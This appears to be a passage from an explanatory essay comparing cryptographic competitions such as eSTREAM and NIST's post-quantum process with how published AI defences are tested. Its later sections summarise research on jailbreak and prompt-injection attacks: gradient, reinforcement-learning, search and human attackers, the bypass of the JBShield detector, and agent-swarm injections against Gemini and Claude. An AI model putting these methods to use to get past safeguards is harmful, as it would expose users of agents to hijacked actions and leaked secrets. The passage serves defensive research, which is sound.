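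The eSTREAM committee had no official figure for how far below 80 bits a cipher's security could fall before it counted as broken. Bernstein asked whether a 2^78 attack would count as a break if a 2^79 attack did not, and raised the same question about 2^75 and 2^64. In his own tables he called a cipher broken only if an attack took less work than 2^64 key tests. That threshold is reasonable, but it does not follow from the definition.

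The two sides could not agree on a unit for measuring the computation needed to break Edon80. The cipher passes a repeating pattern through a chain of 80 small stages, and the key determines what each stage does. Hell and Johansson noticed in *A Key Recovery Attack on Edon80* that the values partway along the chain often start to repeat fairly soon. Their attack guesses the part of the key that controls the last stages, then works backwards from the keystream to find which values could have entered those stages. It does this at several moments when the same values should recur. If no values fit every one of those moments, the guess is wrong.

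Hell and Johansson estimated that their attack on Edon80 takes 2^69 "simple operations". By their reckoning, testing a single key in software takes more than 2^14 operations, so the attack is about 2^25 times faster than brute force. Edon80's designers replied that each "simple operation" takes more work than 2^11 key tests, which would make the attack slower than brute force. The two estimates of the work in an operation, relative to a key test, differ by a factor of at least 2^25, or more than 33 million. Bernstein reports that the designers based their objection on the attack's memory use, much as he had objected to the attack on Achterbahn. Hell and Johansson said that the designers had misunderstood the attack, and Bernstein could not tell from their paper how well it performed. The committee never had to settle the dispute, because it rejected Edon80 mainly for the cipher's performance.

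Cryptographers still have trouble deciding what counts as a break. In 2018 a team claimed an attack on Grain v1 that would need much less computation than brute force, and in 2020 another team showed that it would need more. Banik, Collins and Meier then presented a different attack in *Near Collision Attack Against Grain v1*, which takes 2^74.6 encryptions and 2^80.5 insertions into a table. There are more insertions than possible keys, so the attack beats brute force only if inserting an entry takes less time than testing a key. Banik and colleagues, who include one of Grain's designers, concede that the two might take about the same time.

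### Disputes over the attacker's data

Several attacks would have worked if users had ignored the limits on data. The table gives figures from Bernstein's two surveys.

| Cipher | Keystream the attack needs | Designers' limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon | about 2^152 words | 2^64 bits |
| NLS v2 | about 2^74 words | 2^64 bits |
| Achterbahn-80 | 2^52 bits | 2^44 bits |
| WG v2 | 2^45.2 bits | 2^45 bits |

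Dragon's designers had recommended their limit before anyone published the attack, which needs far more data than the limit allows. Achterbahn's designers, by contrast, introduced a limit of 2^52 bits after one attack and cut it to 2^44 after another. These limits made the attacks impossible, but if designers can tighten the limit after every attack, a cipher can remain unbroken while becoming less and less useful.

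The attack on WG v2 came closest to counting as a break. It needs about 15% more keystream than the rules allow, so it fails under the definition, as the attack on Dragon does. The committee still counted it against the cipher, because a user who slightly exceeded the limit would lose all protection. The committee also thought WG v2 was too large for restricted hardware.

Bernstein and the committee disagreed about NLS v2. Bernstein credited the cipher with its full 128 bits of security because the distinguisher needed more data than the limit allowed. Babbage and colleagues called the same type of attack impractical but wrote that it appeared "to undercut the stated security goal", and they counted this against NLS v2 along with its speed. The committee had good reason to want a safety margin because it was choosing ciphers for other people to use, but the definition cannot determine how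 large that margin should be.

The sharpest disagreement was over Phelix, one of the focus candidates. Wu and Preneel showed how to recover its key if the sender uses the same starting value more than once with the same key. The specifications of Phelix and other stream ciphers forbid this because a repeated starting value produces the same keystream. The committee rejected Phelix because of the attack, saying that "attackers are not usually bound by usage rules". Bernstein replied that the rule applies to the sender, who only has to count 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that a receiver discards a message in which an attacker has repeated a value.

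Under the competition's rules, Bernstein was right. The committee's concern was still sensible, because programmers make mistakes, and a mistake that reveals the key is worse than one that exposes two messages. But if the committee wanted ciphers to withstand such mistakes, it should have stated that requirement in the call for submissions and tested every submission against it.

### Attacks outside the definition

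The game gives the attacker only the cipher's output. A real device may also reveal secrets through the time it takes, the power it uses or other physical effects, which cryptographers call side channels. Bernstein leaves them out of his survey because they depend on how the device is built or programmed. Two programs can run the same cipher and produce identical keystream even though only one of them leaks secrets through side channels.

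AES shows how much this omission can matter. Fast AES software often looks up values in tables, at positions that depend on the key. A processor fetches recently used entries more quickly than others, so an attacker who measures these delays can work out which positions the program used. Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer used this method to steal AES keys from a Linux disk-encryption system. In *Leaks*, Bernstein says that the designers of AES had believed table lookups were safe from timing attacks. He adds that it is extremely difficult to write AES software that is fast and always takes the same time.

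eSTREAM could have tested programs for such leaks, but the results would have applied to those programs and not to the ciphers. HC-128, one of the software ciphers in the portfolio, also relies on tables. In their report on the portfolio, Babbage and colleagues discuss these only as a cause of slow start-up.

### Defining security and proving it

The definition gave attackers and designers a common rule for deciding whether a cipher had been broken, but it could not show that a cipher would never be broken. No eSTREAM cipher came with a proof that every distinguisher must fail.

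Such a proof would be extraordinarily hard to find, because it would also resolve P versus NP, an open problem. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Finding a cipher's key is a problem of this kind, since anyone can check a guess by running the cipher and comparing the output. If all such problems are easy to solve, attackers could find keys efficiently, and secure generators of this kind could not exist, according to the University of Ottawa lecture. A proof that a generator stays secure as its keys grow longer would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

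Cryptographers can, however, prove that one thing is secure if another is. They do this with a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the first into one on the second. The lecture outlines a reduction that explains why cryptanalysts can concentrate on the keystream instead of studying every kind of message.

Suppose an attacker can tell encryptions of message A from encryptions of message B with an advantage of 10%. The attacker must then be able to tell at least one of them, say A, from random bits with an advantage of at least 5%, because otherwise the two could not be 10% apart. The same attacker can be used to tell keystream from random bits, which is the original game. XORing message A with keystream gives a genuine encryption of A, while XORing it with random bits gives random bits. The attacker can tell these results apart, and so has an advantage of at least 5% in the original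 game. Therefore, if no attacker can tell keystream from random bits with an advantage of 5%, no attacker can tell encryptions of two messages apart with an advantage of 10%.

For some generators, there is also a proof that breaking them would solve a well-known mathematical problem. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator, published in 1986, repeatedly squares a secret number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. It outputs the last bit of each result. Anyone who could efficiently tell these bits from random could also factor the product, a problem that mathematicians have studied for centuries. That long study gives users more reason to trust this generator than to trust a new cipher, which only a few people have tried to break.

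This assurance would fail if somebody found a fast way to factor, and it may be weak if the reduction is inefficient. If the reduction turns a distinguisher into a factoring method that runs a trillion times slower, the primes have to be much larger before it guarantees anything useful. The assurance also covers only the generator's output, so a program that runs the generator may still leak information through side channels. Blum–Blum–Shub was never a realistic option for eSTREAM, because it squares a number hundreds of digits long to produce each bit and every submission had to improve on AES.

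## How often do ciphers that survive a competition fail later?

Without a proof of security, the only evidence that a cipher is secure is that skilled people have tried and failed to break it. eSTREAM selected only eight ciphers, too few to show how reliable that evidence is, and withdrew one of them, F-FCSR-H, within five months. NIST's competition for post-quantum cryptography offers a larger sample. It began in 2016 to find schemes that resist attackers with quantum computers. Most submissions were for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The rest were for digital signatures, which show who wrote a message.

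### Failures in NIST's post-quantum competition

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the breaks that cryptanalysts had found by 1 November 2023.

| Group | Schemes | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Survivors of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Survivors that NIST advanced to round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
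| Survivors that NIST dropped | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Round 1 ended in January 2019, after little more than a year of public attack. A quarter of the schemes that survived it were broken within the next five years.

Bernstein counted a scheme as broken if published work showed that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128 is by brute force. NIST had required every submission to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimated would take about 2^143 gates (elementary computing steps). He judged each scheme as submitted in 2017, without later tweaks, and ignored programming errors. Where it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the scheme as unbroken, so the true failure rates could be much higher. But a scheme he counted as broken is sometimes safe in a larger version.

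Bernstein was also a competitor. He wrote in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2020) on behalf of the team behind NTRU Prime, one of the 28 schemes that NIST advanced. But his count is easy to check because he published the data and named the attack behind every break. NIST does not appear to have replied to the count.

The most surprising result is that the schemes NIST chose failed more often than those it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 survivors would have had less than a 1% chance of this result. That figure overstates how unusual the result is, because it also factors in the chance that no more than 12 of the 48 schemes would fail. Given 12 failures, a random choice of 28 would include ten or more of them about 4% of the time.

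Even 4% is too low because, as Bernstein himself points out, related designs were broken together. One paper broke four of the ten (LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC), which all use the same type of mathematics. Another broke both LEDAkem and LEDApkc. NIST had merged several related submissions when it advanced them. If each merged design counts once, 7 of the 24 advanced schemes failed, compared with 2 of the 20 that NIST dropped. A random choice would do at least as badly about 12% of the time. This is weak evidence that NIST chose badly, but it doesn't suggest that NIST could pick out the safer schemes.

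Bernstein offers two explanations for the gap. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes NIST advanced, leaving flaws in the others undiscovered.

### The chance that a survivor is breakable

Bernstein gives a simple model of this risk in *Cryptographic competitions*. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publishes a break of a new scheme within M months, and p(∞) the probability that someone ever does. Suppose a competition lasts 36 months and picks a random scheme from those still unbroken. A share p(36) of the schemes has already gone, which leaves 1 − p(36). Of these, the ones that will fall later make up p(∞) − p(36). The chosen scheme is therefore breakable with probability

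(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein imagines 1,000 proposals, of which cryptanalysts break 100 in the first 36 months and another ten by month 180. At least ten of the 900 that survived the first 36 months were therefore breakable, so the competition has at least a 1.1% chance of choosing a bad one. The chance is higher if more breaks come after month 180. Bernstein remarks that cryptographers worry about a user picking a weak key with probability 2^-64, but do not seem to worry about this much larger risk.

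Going by the publication dates in Bernstein's count, 31 of the 69 schemes in NIST's competition had been broken by the end of 2020, about three years after submission. Two of the other 38, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken in 2022. So 5% of the survivors failed in less than three more years, which is worse than his invented figure.

The model counts every month equally, although a month in which nobody studies a scheme provides no evidence about its security. It also assumes that the public eventually finds every attack and that schemes fail independently, but the four related schemes in NIST's competition did not fail independently.

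A fatal flaw in SIKE went unnoticed for eleven years after the method behind it, SIDH, appeared in 2011. Cloudflare and Google used SIKE in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round because of its small keys and ciphertexts. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks. One of them broke a version meant to match AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Larger keys did not help, since a later improvement broke the largest version, intended to have 256 bits of security, in 11 seconds. Some experts had warned about SIKE earlier, but warnings cannot remove a scheme under a rule that eliminates only broken ones.

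### Scarce analysts and the reward for speed

Competitions are supposed to prevent late failures by getting many experts to study the same schemes. They attract analysts who would otherwise work on other things, and each round eliminates some schemes, so more people can study each one that remains. Bernstein concedes that enough people working on one topic may make discoveries they would not make separately.

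But competitions also give analysts more ciphers to study, many of which would not otherwise exist. Analysts may duplicate each other's work, and the final rounds can be short. In the AES competition, NIST closed comments on the five finalists after nine months. Experts from NESSIE called the effort spent on the finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES, the previous standard.

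NIST still needs more analysis of its candidates. Since 2022 it has been running another competition, for additional digital signatures. In December 2025, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025) encouraged the community on NIST's behalf to keep attacking the candidates and looking for errors in their proofs. Two months later, Le's *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2026) announced an attack that lowered the security of 8 of the 11 proposed versions of one candidate, SNOVA. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) still included SNOVA among the nine schemes that advanced to the third round in May.

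Competitions also reward speed, and the easiest way to make a cipher faster is to make it weaker. NIST's final report on the AES competition rated the security margin of the winner, Rijndael, as "adequate" and that of its rival Serpent as "high". NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. In a second version of Bernstein's model, the competition chooses the fastest survivor instead of a random one. If fast designs are more likely than slow ones to contain flaws that take over 36 months to find, this rule is more likely than random choice to select a flawed cipher.

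A speed contest can improve security if users spend the time they save on extra protection. Bernstein considers eight rounds of Salsa20 enough for 128-bit security, and these take 54 operations per bit of message. A user with time for 80 operations per bit could run 12 rounds, four more than Bernstein considers necessary. In practice designers seldom offer large margins, because a committee may then reject the cipher as too slow, which is what happened to Serpent. Academics also have little reason to demand large margins. They earn their living by publishing papers, and ciphers with twice the necessary rounds would give them far fewer breaks to publish.

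The best evidence in favour of competitions comes from CAESAR, which in 2019 selected six ciphers that both encrypt messages and detect changes to them. Bernstein, the non-voting secretary of its committee, reported in January 2024 that no problems with any of them had become public in 59 months. CAESAR and eSTREAM together chose 14 ciphers, and only one of them (7%), F-FCSR-H, has been seriously broken, though the sample is very small. Both competitions dealt with ciphers that use one shared secret key, a much older field than post-quantum encryption.

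### The attack on HAWK

These failure rates come almost entirely from attacks by people. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate in NIST's additional signature competition. HAWK had passed two rounds of review and had survived for 43 months since its designers first published it in December 2022, longer than the 36 months in Bernstein's example.

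HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To get the secret key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had shown that this would become easier if the attacker knew an extra symmetry of the lattice. The attacker would then only have to find a very short step between points in a lattice of about half the size. They did not know of a symmetry that would work against HAWK, but Mythos found one.

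The work needed to find a short step grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so reducing the dimensions makes the attack much easier. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that attacking HAWK-512 now takes 2^108 gates instead of 2^150, and attacking HAWK-1024 takes 2^182 instead of 2^288. Nobody could carry out either attack, but the estimate for HAWK-512 is well below the 2^143 gates that NIST gives for AES-128, so HAWK-512 would count as broken in Bernstein's survey. The attack works in practice on HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for cryptanalysts, with an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

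Mythos took about 60 hours to find and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in lattices and mostly advised on managing the project. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. They said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameter sizes, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

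HAWK was less trusted than its two rounds of review suggest. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) quotes NIST's May report, which asked for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind HAWK. Saarinen adds that HAWK's designers already knew most of the components of the attack but had not combined them.

AI had also helped to disprove a claimed attack on HAWK. In June 2026 four researchers argued that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret key in polynomial time, so larger keys would offer little extra protection. Their argument depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days programming the method with the help of two AI models. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 on a version twice the size. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published his refutation ten days after the claim appeared. Cong Ling,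 one of the four, later wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and accepted that the assumption was invalid.

### Other AI results in 2026

Anthropic's second main result concerns AES-128, which scrambles each block in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how large the cipher's safety margin is. The best previous attack of this type on seven rounds uses a huge table of fingerprints of the cipher's intermediate states. At one stage the attacker has to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Mythos found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, which makes the guess unnecessary. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Anthropic estimates that, with other improvements, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous one. It still requires encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, so it would not threaten users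 even if AES-128 had only seven rounds.

Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic has so far improved on known attacks against Salsa20 by a factor of less than ten.

A broader test suggests that AI has not made most ciphers easy to break. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 191 schemes to attack, nearly all from NIST's competitions. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which made three of the models. A model had to submit a program that won a security game, such as recovering a key, against newly generated secrets. In games where a random guess is right half the time, the program had to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would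 achieve about once in a thousand tries.

The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes that already had practical attacks, though they may have recalled some of those attacks from published papers. No model carried out the attack on SIKE in the time allowed. The results on the other 142 schemes are more informative, because almost none of those schemes had a published practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength.

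| Cause of the break | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the design | 2 |
| Gap in the specification | 2 |
| Error in the designers' program | 10 |

One of the two design flaws was in SpoC, a cipher for small devices. When a message is empty, one version of SpoC skips a scrambling step, which lets an attacker recover the whole key from two encryptions. Two models found the attack independently.

The other was in KINDI, a public-key scheme from the post-quantum competition. Its designers left out a standard check, in which the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted message and compares the result with what arrived. They had published a proof that KINDI did not need the check. The proof was wrong, and Mythos 5, a newer version of Anthropic's model, used the error to recover the secret key.

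Bernstein had listed KINDI as unbroken in 2023. Counting it as broken raises the number of failures among the 38 schemes that had survived until the end of 2020 from two to three, or 8%. It also raises the number among the 20 schemes that NIST dropped in 2019 from two to three. This gives some support to the idea that the dropped schemes looked safer partly because few people were attacking them.

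### Whether AI ends the shortage of analysts

AI has made attacks much easier to find, but not always easier to check. If an attack runs in practice, anyone can test it on a random key. A cryptographer confirmed the HAWK result within about five hours, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). The attack on seven-round AES requires too much computation to run. Mythos found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Many of the attacks on eSTREAM's ciphers also required too much computation to run. If AI produces hundreds of such attacks, organisers will need more expert time to check them, although Saarinen's work on HAWK shows that AI can help with checking too.

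The number of schemes to study may also grow, because designers who can produce submissions faster will probably produce more of them. Saarinen estimates that programming three new signature schemes would have taken him and his students five times as long without AI. Access to models is another limit. Fluri and colleagues could not test two of the newest models because safeguards blocked the work.

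In Bernstein's model, AI makes p(M) rise sooner but does not change p(∞), because it does not change whether a design has a flaw. Suppose that analysts with AI can do in three months what used to take them three years. A new scheme that survives three months of their attacks then deserves as much trust as an older scheme that survived three years of attacks without AI. But the older scheme's survival is weak evidence that it would withstand analysts with AI, and the only way to find out is to let them attack it.

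Later failure is most concerning for schemes that few people have studied. HAWK, SpoC and KINDI had been public for years before AI found their flaws. Salsa20 and the full AES have so far lost little or no security, despite two decades or more of attacks by cryptanalysts.

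## How have published AI defences fared when others tested them?

People who propose an AI defence usually run the published tests of it themselves. When outsiders have repeated those tests with stronger attacks, most of the defences have failed. This happened first with image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows.

### Defences for image classifiers

Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find such changes by calculating the gradient, which is how much the classifier's error would grow or shrink if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to increase the error, and repeats both steps until the classifier gets the picture wrong.

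Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, apart from two with mathematical proofs. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly.

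All seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by altering each picture at random before classifying it. Changes that would fool the classifier still existed, but attackers could no longer find them with the usual method. Athalye and colleagues overcame the random alterations by averaging the gradient over many of them.

The other two defences used classifiers trained on attacked pictures. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly. That is far from full protection, but the attacks contradicted none of its designers' claims.

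The share of designers who tested their defences against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had helped. They chose 13 defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all 13. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary classifier. The designers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

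Many of the designers had tested their work by reusing an adaptive attack someone else had built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. But no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

### Twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection

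When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations re-tested 12 of these defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose them to cover a wide range of techniques, so they are not a random sample. The team used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an input, see how well it works and revise it:

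- A gradient attacker works much as it does against image classifiers, but changes words instead of pixels.
- A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that receives a reward when its attacks do well, and so learns to write better ones.
- A search attacker uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

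Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attackers they expected to do best against it. The table shows the share of test tasks on which an automated attacker succeeded. The figures for RPO, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from separate tests. For the remaining defences, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the defence can be added to any model.

| Defence | Method | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
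| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to resist known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters the input | 90% |
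| PromptGuard | Filters the input | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters the input | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from following a secret instruction | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | 89% |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending an email. In the test, an agent does office tasks, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions.

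The human attackers did even better than the search attacker. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The human attackers' 100% success rate counts a defence as beaten if any of several hundred people got through, however many attempts they needed. The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%, though at least one attacker still got through. On another task, Spotlighting did not lower the share: 44% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the defence and 29% without it.

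The results do not show which of the 12 defences is best, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one with its designer's own procedure, and these procedures differ. They also gave the attackers large budgets, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. PIGuard did increase that work, raising the median number of attempts before a first success from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

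Nasr and colleagues did not test one important group of defences. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot change the plan. The team skipped these systems because attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is reasonable, though five of the paper's 14 authors had helped to design CaMeL.

### Re-tests in 2026

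Tramèr and colleagues' view that people must build adaptive attacks by hand now looks out of date. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received more than 30 known attack algorithms and tried to write better ones. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed the new algorithms on other models and for a different task, mostly by combining parts of known ones. The attacks work only for someone who has the model's weights. Even so, *Claudini* makes a good case that a defence should have to survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes its designers' claims.

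JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal computations, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on the Llama 3 model. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack that weakens the first signal, so the alarm stays off however strong the second one is. The attack produced a candidate input for 88 of the 100 harmful requests they tried. Of those 88, it succeeded on 47 (53.4%) against the detector and 27 (30.7%) against the full defence. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement defence.

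Derya and Sunar's replacement, RTV, takes 15 measurements from three layers of the model and raises an alarm if the overall pattern is unusual. They then attacked RTV themselves with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

However, RTV detected only 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, an older method that rewrites requests in natural language, while JBShield detected 77%. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model, so outsiders still need to check it.

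Companies have also made the models themselves more resistant. By autumn 2026, attacks people devised in an earlier public contest worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then tried teams of AI agents that shared notes on what worked. The agents found successful attacks on even the most resistant models, and a more capable attacking model did better against every target. An unchanged model can therefore become less resistant over time as attackers get better tools.

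Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products. Their attacker also had an unusually easy goal: to make the agent take an unrelated but often harmless action, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. A model that does this might still refuse to send the user's passwords to a stranger. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes combine several harmless steps into a harmful one.

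### Defences that have held up

The defences that have done best so far do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. Progent, for example, is a separate program that checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues re-tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

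| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking tasks | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, workplace chat tasks | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, other office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack was probably weak. A language model writes Progent's rules and can relax them during a task, so Narisetty and colleagues tried to get them relaxed by disguising the harmful action as a routine step. They tried only this type of adaptive attack, and they think the disguise made the agent less likely to carry out the action. They had no part in designing Progent, but their company, LaunchSafe, is building products on the same principle.

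CaMeL also did well in a comparison in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly written prompt injections. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases with CaMeL and 17.5% with no defence. The new cases were not designed to defeat CaMeL, so this was not an adaptive test. But CaMeL scored only 27.5% for usefulness, whereas a defence called PromptArmor scored 90% and let 7.5% of attacks through.

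In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets, such as a database access code, and had an AI attacker try to extract them. A simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the model's instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attempts. This is the most impressive figure, but the researchers also detected leaks by searching for exact text, so both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret given away in disguised form.

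Clever wording can't override rules outside the model, but these rules protect only against what someone can write a rule for. Narisetty and colleagues note that rules about actions don't stop planted text from making a summary misleading. They also work poorly when the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one.

### Why designers' own tests mislead

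A fixed set of attacks can make a useless defence look perfect. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the attack never succeeded. Their search attacker succeeded on 75% of the same tasks. Anyone testing a new defence on that model with the standard attack could therefore have reported a 0% attack success rate, even if the defence did nothing.

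Generic attack software is not much better, because it may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) tested the defence of the same name against a published program that improves its attacks by trial and error. In most tests no attempt earned any reward, so the program had nothing to learn from. Other designers could easily have presented this result as a success, but *RAISED* states that such a failure "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

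Short tests can also miss weaknesses. Deep and colleagues' attacker made ten attempts per round. None of the five individual defences that relied on a model had a major leak in the first 25 rounds, but all five did between rounds 39 and 277. The leaks came suddenly, after long periods in which almost no attempts worked, so a designer who stopped testing at round 25 would have had little warning. Combining these defences helped. In 5,000 attempts, the combination without the output filter leaked a few fragments of the instructions but none of the secrets.

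Designers also have little reason to search harder for flaws in their own defences. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), Nicholas Carlini, who worked on the re-tests of 2018, 2020 and 2025, points out that researchers who break their own new defence have nothing to publish after months of work. Their time is also limited, and he does not accuse them of cheating. Reviewers often miss weak testing because few of them are experts in attacking defences.

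Some people attack their own work. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and was later one of the researchers who broke it, but by then StruQ was already published, and breaking it contributed to a new paper.

### Rivals as attackers

eSTREAM's designers had the same blind spots, but they were competing with people who had both the skill and a reason to look for flaws. The break of F-FCSR-H, for example, came from two designers of a rival cipher. A break could remove a competitor and was also worth publishing.

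AI researchers gain less from attacking a rival's defence than entrants in a cipher competition do, because a conference can accept any number of defences. But they sometimes re-test older defences to show that their own is better. In one such comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% across existing defences with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which also proposes new ways to detect prompt injection, cites a 2025 re-test by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested.

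These comparisons are useful evidence about the older defences but weaker evidence about the new one, because its designers choose the attacks and have an incentive to try harder against their rivals' work than against their own. In eSTREAM, by contrast, designers attacked one another's ciphers.

The shortage of skilled attackers is at least as bad in AI as it was in eSTREAM. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defences against attacks on classifiers, or 150 to 300 in total. He and three colleagues had needed two months to break 13, so at that rate they could have tested fewer than 80 in a year, even if they had done nothing else.

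Nobody knows exactly how often published defences fail, because re-testers pick the defences that interest them. The 13 failures out of 13 in 2020 are therefore not a failure rate for the whole field. The 2018 figure is more informative because it covers nearly all the relevant defences from one conference. Seven of those nine failed at least partly, compared with just over half of eSTREAM's submissions in the first year.

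eSTREAM also had a way to follow up a break. When designers repaired a cipher, the new version went back to the same cryptanalysts, who broke ABC three times in this way. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield has no such next round to enter, so its safety record will depend on whether another team happens to choose it.

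## What have open contests for AI defences shown?

A few AI contests since 2017 have worked much like eSTREAM, with some teams submitting defences and others attacking them. More often, the organisers supply the AI systems and outsiders only attack.

### Image classifiers in 2017

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised an early contest like eSTREAM for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that attacks by independent teams, all trying to win, provide stronger evidence than a designer's own tests but weaker evidence than a proof.

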